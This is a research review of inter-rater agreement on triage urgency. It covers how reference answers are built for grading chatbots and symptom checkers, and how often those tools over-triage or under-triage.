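Several reviews have pooled studies of agreement on hospital triage scales. A letter called *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* cites a pooled coefficient of 0.791 for ESI. *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* (2017) found 0.751 across seven studies. *The Reliability of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale* (Mirhaghi, Heydari and colleagues, 2015) found 0.672 across 14 studies of that scale, which also has five levels. *The reliability of the Australasian Triage Scale* (Ebrahimi, Heydari and colleagues, 2015) found a much lower coefficient, 0.428.

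Researchers conventionally call anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "good" or "substantial", so three of the four scales earn that label. It is easy to read too much into the label, since the Manchester review reports a coefficient of 0.751 alongside a mistriage rate above 50%. The reviews also accepted whatever coefficients the original studies reported, so a scale can rank higher if more of its studies used weighted coefficients. The gap between ESI and Manchester is too small to mean much. The Australasian result is harder to attribute to differences in method, and it shows that a protocol does not guarantee agreement.

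Studies of agreement are often weak. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, found 11. It rated nine as low quality and one as medium, and excluded the other because too many participants had dropped out.

Most researchers use written cases so that many nurses can rate the same patient. Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015), in *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, gave ten nurses in Riyadh 160 cases drawn from their hospital's records. Kappa between senior and junior nurses was 0.632 unweighted and 0.770 with quadratic weights. Less experienced raters did worse in *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, where 59 senior medical students and 43 junior doctors rated 25 written cases on the South African scale. Unweighted kappa was 0.28 for the students and 0.29 for the doctors.

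Agreement may be higher for live patients than for written cases. Alquraini and colleagues defend their use of written cases by citing an earlier experiment with nine research nurses. Two or three nurses at a time independently triaged each patient on arrival. Six months later, the same nurses rated written versions of the cases they had triaged. The agreement coefficient was 0.90 for live patients and 0.76 for written cases. A nurse at the bedside can see how ill someone looks, which a written case may omit or describe badly.

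Other studies of real patients report much lower figures. In one study from the systematic review, nurses used a computerised version of the Canadian scale on 569 patients, and the unweighted kappa was 0.40. In *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage* (Howlett and Atkinson, 2012), a trained nurse re-triaged patients from their charts, and kappa was about 0.60 in both a trial of 2,838 patients and another of 3,091.

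The 0.90 and the 0.40 are closer than they look. The 0.90 is an intraclass correlation, which *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* describes as equivalent, under certain conditions, to a kappa with quadratic weights, while the 0.40 is unweighted. The experiment with the nine nurses is still the best evidence on how live and written cases compare, because it used the same nurses, patients and statistic for both. A chatbot conversation is closer to a written case, so the experiment's written-case result, 0.76, is the more relevant of the two.

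### Clinicians without a protocol

Clinicians who judge chatbot advice often have no protocol, only a description of the patient and a definition of each urgency level. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on how much clinicians agree when they work this way.

The researchers started from 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. A language model wrote a vignette for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. Level A meant self-care or an appointment already booked, B an assessment within a week, C an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and D emergency care now. Fifty clinicians then rated the vignettes without seeing the intended levels or one another's answers. Each vignette received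 five to eight ratings, for a total of 664.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on urgency 63.1% of the time, slightly less than if one clinician in six had disagreed with the others on every case. Kappa was 0.502, which implies that they would have agreed about 26% of the time by chance. A clinician and a chatbot agreed less often, 58.2% of the time.

The disagreement was uneven. The researchers called a vignette clear if at least 75% of its ratings fell on one level, and 62 vignettes met that standard. Another 48 were edge cases, meaning that all the ratings, or all but one, fell within two adjacent levels. Only two were unclear. The clear cases were mostly at the ends of the scale:

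| Level | Vignettes written for this level | Vignettes clinicians clearly placed here |
|---|---|---|
| A: self-care or existing appointment | 28 | 18 |
| B: within a week | 28 | 6 |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 28 | 9 |
| D: emergency care now | 28 | 29 |

Clinicians seldom reached consensus on "within a week" or "within 24–48 hours". They clearly placed 29 vignettes in the emergency level, but the researchers had written only 28 for it, so the clinicians must have treated at least one case as more urgent than intended.

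Part of the dip in agreement in the middle would occur on any scale. A clinician who is slightly more cautious than average can rate a level B case as C, and a slightly less cautious one can rate it as A, but an emergency can only be rated lower.

These clinicians may have agreed less than specialists would have. The researchers checked their medical licences but recorded a specialty for only 12 of them, including seven general practitioners and one psychiatrist. The clinicians spent an average of about 1.7 minutes on each vignette and never discussed a case. But many people with a mental health problem would see a general practitioner first, so a panel of psychiatrists might make the advice they would otherwise get look better than it is.

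Specialists can disagree even more. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* compared triage decisions for patients at an emergency eye clinic. Agreement between the two ophthalmologists who reviewed cases was only 0.22. An American study of another eye tool had reported agreement of 0.91 between the tool and its reference standard. The Eye+Dot researchers suggest that wider urgency bands may explain the difference. The American study had three bands: the same day, one to four weeks, and non-urgent. With wide bands, doctors can easily choose the same one even if they would disagree about the exact day.

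Evidence from telephone triage is less direct, because two clinicians rarely assess the same call. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* examined 177,786 calls that 259 clinicians handled with digital triage software. The average clinician chose an urgent outcome for 53% of calls, but the middle half of clinicians ranged from 38% to 70%. Clinicians near the top of the full range had 55 times the odds of choosing an urgent outcome compared with those near the bottom, which is roughly the difference between choosing one for 88% of calls and for 12%.

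Some of this gap must come from the callers, since one clinician may take more serious calls than another. For 98,946 calls, the researchers also knew what level the call handler had chosen. The odds that a clinician would raise that level varied about fivefold between clinicians, as did the odds of lowering it. This difference is still large, and it is probably a better guide to how much the clinicians themselves differ.

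### Why another study reports 0.90

Three physicians set the reference answers in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, and the kappa among them was 0.90. The physical complaints in that study may be easier to triage than psychiatric ones, because blood tests and vital signs can settle some physical cases. That could explain part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.502, but the two studies also asked their clinicians to do different things.

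All three physicians co-wrote the ChatGPT Health study. One of them compiled the relevant guidelines for each scenario, with 75 citations in total, and the three then assigned levels independently, using those guidelines and their own expertise. Weilnhammer's 50 clinicians had no such guidelines and did not help design the study.

The three physicians could also give a range, naming one level if the evidence supported it and two adjacent levels if both were reasonable. They ended up with 30 clear cases and 30 edge cases. For a suspected blood clot in the leg, one of the edge cases, a physician inclined towards the emergency department and a colleague inclined towards an appointment the next day could both answer "either". Weilnhammer's clinicians had to choose one level, so the same two opinions would have counted as disagreement. Their measured agreement would have been much higher if they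 could have given a range, since 110 of their 112 vignettes were either clear or split between neighbouring levels.

The choice of raters also affects agreement. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* pools studies of agreement on triage for children and reports almost perfect agreement between physicians and experts. But that result came from a single study, and the paper notes that the experts who run such research may choose physicians very similar to themselves. Three co-authors who serve as raters could also be very similar to one another.

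The 0.90 figure is good evidence that three people read the same guidelines in the same way, as one would want for a careful reference answer. It doesn't measure whether a doctor outside the team would give that answer. The 0.502 figure comes much closer to measuring that, at least for psychiatric cases, because it describes how consistently clinicians who were recruited separately choose a single urgency level.

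### Why clinicians disagree

Clinicians sometimes disagree because facts are missing. If a vignette doesn't mention whether a patient with a headache has a stiff neck, one clinician may assume the neck is normal and another may worry that nobody checked. The letter on triage scales attributes some poor results to such gaps. It discusses a study in which kappa was only 0.33 for nurses and 0.18 for nursing students, and argues that people judge the same case differently when a scenario doesn't define the complaint, vital signs or patient characteristics.

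In telephone triage, clinicians can miss information because they don't ask for it. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* describes a study in which actors posed as patients and rang 17 out-of-hours centres in the Netherlands. Call handlers asked, on average, 21% of the questions that the agreed standard required. Two call handlers who each ask a fifth of the questions may ask different ones, and so judge the same patient's urgency from different information.

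Clinicians can also estimate the danger differently from the same facts. A doctor who once missed a clot will probably judge a swollen calf differently from one who has seen fifty harmless ones. *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, which tested 361 nurses on written cases, found that agreement with the correct answers varied with the nurses' experience. Choosing the right discriminator, the sign that determines the urgency level, explained 77% of the variation in whether nurses chose the right level, while choosing the right flowchart for the patient's complaint explained only 16%. Nurses who chose the wrong flowchart could still reach the right level if they recognised the dangerous sign.

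Clinicians who estimate the same risk can still give different advice, because they may differ in how much risk they accept. If two doctors both put the chance of a clot at 3%, one may send the patient to hospital tonight while the other is content with a scan tomorrow. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* offers a way to estimate how much risk individual nurses accept in telephone triage. It also warns that nurses who follow intuition and personal opinion instead of the protocol are likely to reach divergent decisions.

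In a Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls. General practitioners under-triaged 7.3% of their calls to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 3.7% for nurses using decision software. But the nurses over-triaged significantly more often, in 9.1% of calls. Much of the difference looks like a choice about which error to risk, whether the software made the nurses more cautious or they already were.

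Local services affect these choices too. In the Riyadh hospital, patients at the two most urgent levels all go to the same critical care area, where staff see them almost immediately, so a nurse has little reason to distinguish level 1 from level 2. Alquraini and colleagues add that the department is crowded and that coworkers often question the nurses' ratings, which puts pressure on their decisions. The Manchester review found higher agreement in countries closer to the UK, where the system began. Local services may also have influenced Weilnhammer's clinicians, at least 40 of whom lived in the UK and eight in the US or Canada, because "within a week" is of little use to a doctor whose patients wait a month for an appointment.

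Individual raters are also inconsistent. When the Ghanaian trainees rated a case a second time, they gave the same answer only 74% of the time, although 97% of their second answers were within one level of the first. Two raters this inconsistent are unlikely to agree with each other much more often than that.

More facts or better questions can reduce disagreement that comes from missing information, and evidence about how often a symptom proves dangerous can bring doctors' estimates of risk closer together. Doctors may still disagree about how much risk they should accept.

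### Where agreement is strong

Clinicians rarely differ by more than one level and usually agree about obvious emergencies, so urgency is not just a matter of opinion. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* reports that agreement among 423 Swedish nurses was 85.4% at the most urgent level and 65.1% at the least urgent, but only 32 to 40% at the three levels between. Agreement on the psychiatric ratings was also higher at the extremes than in the middle, and the Dutch researchers describe call handlers as very accurate on highly urgent cases and less accurate on the rest.

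Agreement is not always highest for the most urgent cases. In an Australian study of 31 nurses in the same systematic review, agreement was highest at level 3, at 79%, and lowest at level 5, at 38.7%. The Riyadh nurses also agreed most at level 3. JournalFeed's *ESI* summarises a study of 87 nurses in the US, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil, who chose the correct level for 59% of written cases and did best at medium acuity. Ten of the written cases in the Australian study covered all five levels, so one ambiguous case could have changed its figures substantially. The habits of a particular department may explain the Riyadh result. Still, clinicians may disagree about the most urgent cases, because an emergency that depends on noticing a slow deterioration can be harder to recognise than an unconscious patient who has stopped breathing.

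The pooled results for ESI and Manchester, compared with the psychiatric ratings, suggest that trained protocol users generally agree with each other more than clinicians working from definitions alone. The comparison is rough because the patients differ and some of the pooled studies used weighted measures of agreement. The Belgian nurses had just completed ESI training but still under-triaged more than a third of the high-risk cases.

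## Turning clinicians' judgements into a reference answer

Clinicians often choose different urgency levels for the same patient, but a study that grades a chatbot usually needs one reference answer for each vignette. Researchers can derive that answer from clinicians' judgements in several ways, and the method they choose can change the chatbot's score even when its advice stays the same.

### One author's answer

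The quickest method is to have the vignette's writer set the answer. But the writer usually starts with a condition and invents a patient who has it, so they know the diagnosis before choosing the urgency, while a clinician or chatbot starts with only the symptoms. Kopka and Feufel (2026) report in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that some studies rely on a single physician, and that in others the researchers decide the answers themselves.

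El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, tested how far other doctors agree with such answers. A group of general practitioners (GPs) from the Royal College of General Practitioners had written 139 vignettes and given each an answer of self-care, primary care or urgent care. Three GPs from outside the group then answered the same vignettes without seeing the original answers.

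| Who set the answers | Self-care | Primary care | Urgent care | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College group | 22 | 85 | 32 | 0 |
| Outside GP 1 | 19 | 72 | 45 | 3 |
| Outside GP 2 | 15 | 86 | 38 | 0 |
| Outside GP 3 | 15 | 41 | 83 | 0 |

The third GP chose urgent care for more than twice as many patients as the second. A cautious symptom checker would look accurate when compared with the third GP's answers but too cautious when compared with the second's.

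Part of the difference between the College and the outside GPs comes from their instructions. The College based its answer on the most likely diagnosis, while the outside GPs had to use the most serious diagnosis on their list. If a patient probably has indigestion but might be having a heart attack, the first rule can lead to self-care and the second leads to urgent care. The instructions don't explain the gap between 38 and 83 among the outside GPs, because all three had the same ones.

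The researchers then merged the two sets of diagnoses and based each final answer on the most serious diagnosis. Advice from Healthily, a symptom checker whose maker funded the study, matched the College's answers in 43.3% of tests and the merged answers in 61.9%. El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking symptom checkers, because another panel can always change the answers.

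The revised answers probably had a smaller effect than those two percentages suggest. Healthily's output should have been the same in both comparisons, but the number of tests listed as having no triage advice from it differs. It is 127 of 556 in the comparison with the College's answers and only 14 in the comparison with the merged answers. If we leave out the tests without advice, Healthily matched 56% of the College's answers and 63% of the merged answers.

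### The most that any answer can match

Asking several clinicians to vote independently makes the answer less dependent on one person. We can use the asthma patient introduced earlier to work out how much less. The ChatGPT Health study treats the emergency department as the only correct answer for this patient, but *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physician who audited its repeat of the test disagreed. Suppose, for illustration, that 62.5% of clinicians would say "doctor in 24–48 hours" and 37.5% would say "emergency department now".

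Two clinicians picked at random agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second:

0.625² + 0.375² = 0.391 + 0.141 = 0.531

They therefore agree 53.1% of the time. A chatbot whose answer is always "24–48 hours" matches a random clinician 62.5% of the time, and one whose answer is always "emergency department" matches 37.5% of the time. Switching between the two answers gives a rate in between. The ceiling for this case is therefore 62.5%, the share of clinicians who chose the most common answer.

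The ceiling for a whole set of vignettes is the average of these shares. If clinicians are unanimous on half the cases and split like this on the other half, the ceiling is about 81%. A chatbot that agreed with individual clinicians 80% of the time on that set could improve its score by only about one percentage point.

Studies usually score a chatbot against a panel's majority answer instead. With three clinicians, "emergency department" wins if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

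0.375³ + 3 × 0.375² × 0.625 = 0.053 + 0.264 = 0.316

If many research teams each recruited three clinicians, about 32% of the teams would make the emergency department the correct answer. They would count "see a doctor tomorrow" as under-triage, and the other 68% would count it as correct. Larger panels give a steadier answer:

| Clinicians on the panel | Chance that the majority says "emergency department" | Average share of clinicians who agree with the panel's answer |
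|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 53% |
| 3 | 32% | 55% |
| 5 | 28% | 56% |
| 11 | 19% | 58% |
| 51 | 3% | 62% |

With 51 clinicians, the reference answer hardly depends on who took part, so a chatbot that always answered "24–48 hours" would almost always be marked right on this case. But more than a third of clinicians would still give the patient different advice, however large the panel.

Whether that matters depends on why they disagree. If every clinician wavers over this patient and would choose the emergency department on three days out of eight, the disagreement is random variation, and a large panel averages it out. If instead three clinicians in eight would always choose the emergency department because they accept less risk than their colleagues, a large panel gives an accurate measure of the size of each group, but a vote can't settle how much risk the patient should run. In most studies,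 each clinician judges a case only once, so the results can't distinguish between these two situations.

Even the rule for breaking ties involves a choice about risk. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested a chatbot made by the health technology company Verily on 772 synthetic cases. They assigned five physicians to each case, took the most common answer, and resolved ties in favour of the more urgent level. The chatbot under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and over-triaged 11.0% of the less urgent ones. When the researchers resolved ties in favour of the less urgent level, the rates for the same advice were 5.6% and 13.8% respectively.

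### Discussion until the panel agrees

Discussion can resolve some disagreements that a vote would leave in place. If one physician overlooked a blood thinner, a colleague can point it out. Kopka and Feufel recommend that two panels rate the cases separately and then discuss any differences until they reach a consensus.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* describes a careful way to produce a reference answer with one panel. Three senior emergency physicians independently triaged 657 cases and disagreed on 155 (23.6%). They then discussed those cases, without knowing which of their ratings had differed, and settled each by majority vote.

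Once physicians have met and agreed on an answer for every case, the labels no longer show where they first disagreed. A physician who changed their answer in the meeting may still treat the next similar patient as before. Discussion also gives more influence to the most persuasive or senior physicians, which independent voting avoids. Publishing the first votes alongside the final answers would show readers which cases were disputed.

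### Citing a guideline

Researchers can also take the answer from a published guideline. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) compared symptom checkers' advice on 50 vignettes with national guidelines. Anyone can look up the guideline, and the answer doesn't depend on which physicians are on the team.

Physicians can still disagree about risk when they have a guideline, because the committee that wrote it had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The committee's decision has more authority than the opinion of three physicians, but a physician who accepts less risk may still send the patient in sooner. Someone also has to choose the guideline that fits the patient, as one of the physicians did in the ChatGPT Health study.

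### Leaving out disputed cases

Researchers may drop a disputed case if they doubt its answer. In the set described above, where half the cases are unanimous and half are split, dropping the split cases raises the ceiling from 81% to 100% but also removes the patients whose urgency was hard to judge.

The Verily study shows how much this can change a result. Patwardhan and colleagues report the chatbot's errors for all cases and for those on which every physician agreed. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the errors on cases on which physicians disagreed.

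| Error | All cases | Unanimous cases | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of urgent cases | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 3 of 312 (1.0%) | 25 of 94 (26.6%) |
| Under-triage of non-urgent cases | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 52 of 213 (24.4%) |
| Over-triage | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 1 of 97 (1.0%) | 39 of 267 (14.6%) |

The researchers set a limit for each kind of error before the test and required the whole margin of uncertainty to fall below that limit. The chatbot failed on both kinds of under-triage, but it would have passed on all three kinds of error if only the unanimous cases had been counted.

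The unanimous cases make up a little over half of the total. They include 77% of the urgent cases but only five of the 59 self-care cases, so they provide very little evidence on whether the chatbot sends people to a doctor unnecessarily.

Reporting both figures is better than choosing one. The 1.0% is still useful because it shows that the chatbot rarely missed an emergency that every physician recognised. The 26.6% is harder to interpret, because some of those 25 replies may have been dangerous, while others may have matched the advice of one or two physicians on the panel.

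A statistical filter can also remove hard cases. Kopka and Feufel suggest first trying the vignettes on a few symptom checkers and excluding any that the better programs are no more likely to get right than the worse ones. This removes badly written cases, but it could also remove an emergency with unusual symptoms that even the best programs miss. Kopka and Feufel also allow researchers to exclude cases that no program solves, but advise keeping realistic ones that physicians can solve, to avoid inflating the scores.

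### Accepting a range

Another option is to keep a disputed case and accept two answers. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* acknowledges that a vignette may have more than one correct triage level, because the patient may need a scan or blood test before anyone can be sure. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a reply to an edge case counts as correct if it matches either of the two accepted levels.

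Accepting a range of urgency levels seems fair for a patient like the one in the asthma example, but it also makes a high score easier to get. On a four-level scale, a program that answered at random would match a single level 25% of the time and fall within a two-level range 50% of the time. ChatGPT Health's replies fell within the accepted range for 96.0% of edge-case tests, while its accuracy on clear cases works out at about 66%. Because the two figures were scored differently, they don't show that ChatGPT Health handles ambiguous patients better than straightforward ones.

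*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives scores under both rules for the same replies to questions about breathing problems:

| Model | Exact match | Exact or acceptable match |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 75.3% |

Each model gained 11 or 12 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Comparisons between models in one study may therefore still hold if the rule changes, but comparing an exact score from one study with a range score from another would be misleading.

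Accepting a range of answers can also hide a consistent tendency. When both "24–48 hours" and "emergency department" were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. A chatbot that always chose the more urgent option would have received the same score, although it would have sent far more people to hospital. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting which end of the range a chatbot favours.

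The same study defines an "acceptable clinical floor", the least urgent level that the physicians considered safe for a vignette. Only 0.6% of replies to edge cases fell below it. A floor is a good way to look for dangerous delays, but it can't detect over-triage.

### Physician-written rubrics

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores a reply against a list of criteria instead of assigning it one urgency level. Physicians write the list, called a rubric, for each conversation, and each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. It found a median of 12 criteria per question, and about 30% of all criteria described content to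 avoid.

A rubric can give credit for safety-netting and for asking a useful question, which a single triage level can't, but the total score can hide a triage error. Suppose a user reports dizziness and weakness on one side of the body, and a rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the signs of a stroke and 5 for asking when the weakness began. A reply that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 20, the same as one that explains the signs, asks the question and recommends an appointment next week. To assess triage, a researcher has to check the ambulance criterion separately.

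Physicians sorted HealthBench's conversations about emergency referrals into emergencies, non-emergencies and a conditional category. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) says the conditional category covers users who may need immediate emergency care, depending on something they haven't mentioned. A person who types only that they feel dizzy would probably belong there. The category is valuable because physicians can agree that the answer depends on a missing fact, instead of each guessing it. The study tested models on the 453 conversations in which one category had a clear majority of the physicians' votes, so it too left out some disputed cases.

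Rubrics reduce disagreement between clinicians but do not eliminate it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a reply met a particular criterion, nearly all with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Judging whether a reply meets a criterion should be easier than choosing an urgency level from scratch.

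Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement between physicians. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4%. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

The analysis also offers some evidence against the idea of two settled camps. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and since no physician graded the same case twice, Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of it came from individual physicians being inconsistent. Judging a reply against a criterion is different from deciding how much risk a patient should take, so physicians may still divide into camps over risk.

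Clinicians seem to agree less when they give an overall mark than when they judge yes-or-no criteria. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated the safety and accuracy of triage advice from 1 to 6. They gave the same mark 37.5% of the time and were within one point 87.5% of the time.

### What later happened to the patient

Researchers can also start from what happened to real patients. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) uses reports that Swedish health services sent to the national inspectorate about telephone triage mistakes that had seriously harmed a patient or could have. The researchers turned 69 of 146 reports into vignettes, and seven physicians played the patients and entered their symptoms into a symptom checker. The researchers discarded five vignettes that were too vague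 and any trial in which a physician had added or left out symptoms. In the remaining 390 trials, the advice matched the reference answer 91% of the time, which the researchers call accuracy, and was at least as urgent 94% of the time, which they call safety.

The 91% largely measures how faithfully the symptom checker reproduces Sweden's national telephone triage protocol. The inspectorate's reports did not state the correct urgency, so three of the researchers worked it out from that protocol, which is also the source of the symptom checker's rules. The researchers also excluded patients with extremely unusual symptoms, on the grounds that the protocol could not have caught them. The figures therefore do not mean that the symptom checker would have prevented nine in ten of the original mistakes.

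The mix of cases also helped, because the reference answer was "immediately" in 294 of the 390 trials. A program that told everyone to seek care immediately would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety.

Ilicki and colleagues cite earlier research on malpractice claims from the Swedish helpline, which found that the main causes of error were staff not following the protocol and not listening to the caller. A program that always asks the required questions could prevent some of those errors if patients answer accurately.

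Judging advice by bad outcomes also introduces hindsight. Suppose 1,000 people call a helpline with the same mild headache and no warning signs, and a nurse tells all of them to wait. Two turn out to have bleeding around the brain. An inspector who sees only those two cases may conclude that the nurse made a serious mistake, but the nurse had the same facts about all 1,000 callers. Whether "wait" was good advice depends on whether a risk of 2 in 1,000 justifies sending everyone to hospital. Ilicki and colleagues accept that some of the patients they excluded had probably received the right advice for their symptoms at the time.

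A good outcome does not prove that the advice was right either. Someone who is told to sleep off crushing chest pain may wake up feeling fine, but the advice would still have been reckless. Early treatment can also make a necessary hospital visit look unnecessary, because the patient recovers quickly.

To guard against hindsight, the three senior physicians who reviewed the 657 cases saw only what was known at triage, not the test results, the final diagnosis or where the patient went next. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compares its system's urgency levels both with expert consensus and with how severe the patient's condition proved to be. Using both references makes it possible to see when they imply different urgency levels.

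Researchers can also avoid hindsight by using the level that a doctor assigned when the patient arrived. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* did this for 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, where 25 emergency physicians had assigned the levels. Doctors consulted a senior colleague when unsure, but most levels reflect one doctor's judgement, so the reference includes any inconsistency between doctors. The best of seven language models matched the assigned level 61.7% of the time. That could be poor or close to the best achievable result, depending on how often two of those doctors would have agreed.

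### Could an AI be better than its reference?

Disagreement among the clinicians who set the reference answers limits how often an AI system's answers can match theirs. The system might still judge urgency better than the clinicians do, since their disagreement doesn't limit how good its advice can be.

If sending the asthma patient to the emergency department is the better advice, a chatbot that always gives it will still match only 37.5% of clinicians, and a large panel will almost always mark it wrong. That chatbot will score lower than one that gives the worse but more popular advice.

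For the same reason, a chatbot can agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other without being a better judge of urgency. In the asthma example, a chatbot that always gives the most common answer, "24–48 hours", matches a random clinician 62.5% of the time, while two clinicians match each other 53.1% of the time. Something similar may explain a HealthBench result in *Does the Citation Matter?*, where GPT-4.1's judgements of whether replies met the criteria agreed with physicians' at 0.707, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute a similar result in another study to the models being more consistent, not to better judgement.

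An AI can score low because its reference answer is wrong, but when five physicians independently agree that a patient needs emergency care and a chatbot recommends rest, the chatbot is much more likely to be wrong. The argument that the reference is wrong is stronger when physicians disagree, but it still needs evidence from outside the panel. Outcomes can supply that evidence if researchers count them across many patients, because individual luck then largely averages out. If people who followed a chatbot's advice had fewer dangerous delays than similar people who followed clinicians' advice, and no more needless hospital visits, its disagreements with the panel would count in its favour.

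The Swedish study contains such a disagreement. When a child is unusually thirsty or urinating a lot, the national protocol calls for an assessment within a few hours. The symptom checker's designers deliberately extended this to 24 hours if the child has none of several other signs, such as vomiting, confusion or weight loss. That decision accounts for 14 of the 25 trials that the researchers counted as under-triage. The longer limit may spare families a needless rush to hospital or delay treatment for children with newly developed diabetes. Finding out would require following a large number of such children.

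## How often symptom checkers and chatbots over-triage and under-triage

Much of what researchers know about symptom checkers' errors comes from a single set of 45 vignettes. Semigran, Linder and colleagues took them from textbooks and other medical sources for *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), the first systematic test of these programs. Fifteen were emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung; fifteen needed a doctor but not an emergency department, such as a middle-ear infection; and fifteen needed only self-care, such as a cold.

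### Symptom checkers in 2015 and 2020

The 2015 test covered 23 symptom checkers, 15 of which gave triage advice. That advice matched the reference answer 57% of the time. Accuracy fell as cases became less urgent, from 80% for emergencies to 55% for non-emergencies and 33% for self-care cases. Semigran and colleagues called the advice "generally risk averse". Individual programs scored between 33% and 78%. One of them, iTriage, sent everyone to hospital, which is enough to score 33% on this set.

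Malte Schmieding and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with 22 symptom checkers and the same reference answers. They report a median accuracy of 55.8% in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, compared with 59.1% for the 2015 programs. Accuracy had changed little, but the balance between over-triage and under-triage had shifted. The table covers only programs that could recommend all three levels, 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020.

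| Reference answer | Year | Advice: emergency care | Advice: see a doctor | Advice: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2015 | **79.2%** | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| Emergency | 2020 | **57.4%** | 39.6% | 2.9% |
| Non-emergency | 2015 | 32.0% | **57.8%** | 10.1% |
| Non-emergency | 2020 | 12.6% | **71.7%** | 15.6% |
| Self-care | 2015 | 18.1% | 36.2% | **45.6%** |
| Self-care | 2020 | 3.1% | 51.2% | **45.5%** |

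In 2015, these programs over-triaged almost three times as often as they under-triaged. By 2020, the two errors were nearly equally common, at 131 and 118. The programs sent 8% of non-emergency and self-care cases to emergency care, down from 25%, but they now missed more than 40% of emergencies.

Part of this change comes from testing different programs, since only eight of the original 15 were still available. Schmieding's team also changed one rule. When a program gave different advice for each possible diagnosis, they used the advice for the first diagnosis, whereas Semigran's team had used the most urgent advice. But that affected only three programs, at least two of which are not in the table because they never recommend self-care. A separate Australian test in 2020 found that the typical program caught only about 62% of emergencies, so the loss of caution was probably real.

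The programs' diagnoses had, if anything, improved. In both years, though, the triage advice was wrong in about 38% of the cases where the first diagnosis was right. In 2015, the advice was too urgent in 52 of those 57 cases, compared with 46 of 88 in 2020. The change therefore seems to come partly from how developers converted a diagnosis into advice.

The programs behind these averages differ widely. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that one of the 2020 programs, Ada, recognised 89% of the emergencies. Schmieding and colleagues also compared the programs with laypeople who had triaged the same vignettes. Four of the 22 programs were better than the typical layperson at deciding whether a case was an emergency, and five others were better at deciding whether it needed a doctor at all.

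### Why published accuracy runs from 26% to 88%

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review published in 2025, gathered 19 studies of self-triage. Average accuracy in a study ranged from 26% to 88% for symptom checkers, from 58% to 70% for language models, and from 47% to 62% for laypeople. The review also averaged the results by urgency level:

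| Reference answer | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models in the review included GPT-3, GPT-4 and competing models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their developers have since replaced all of them, so the figures are useful as a baseline but don't show how current chatbots perform. The narrow range for language models is also weak evidence that they perform consistently, because only four studies tested them, and three of those used Semigran's vignettes or cases based on them.

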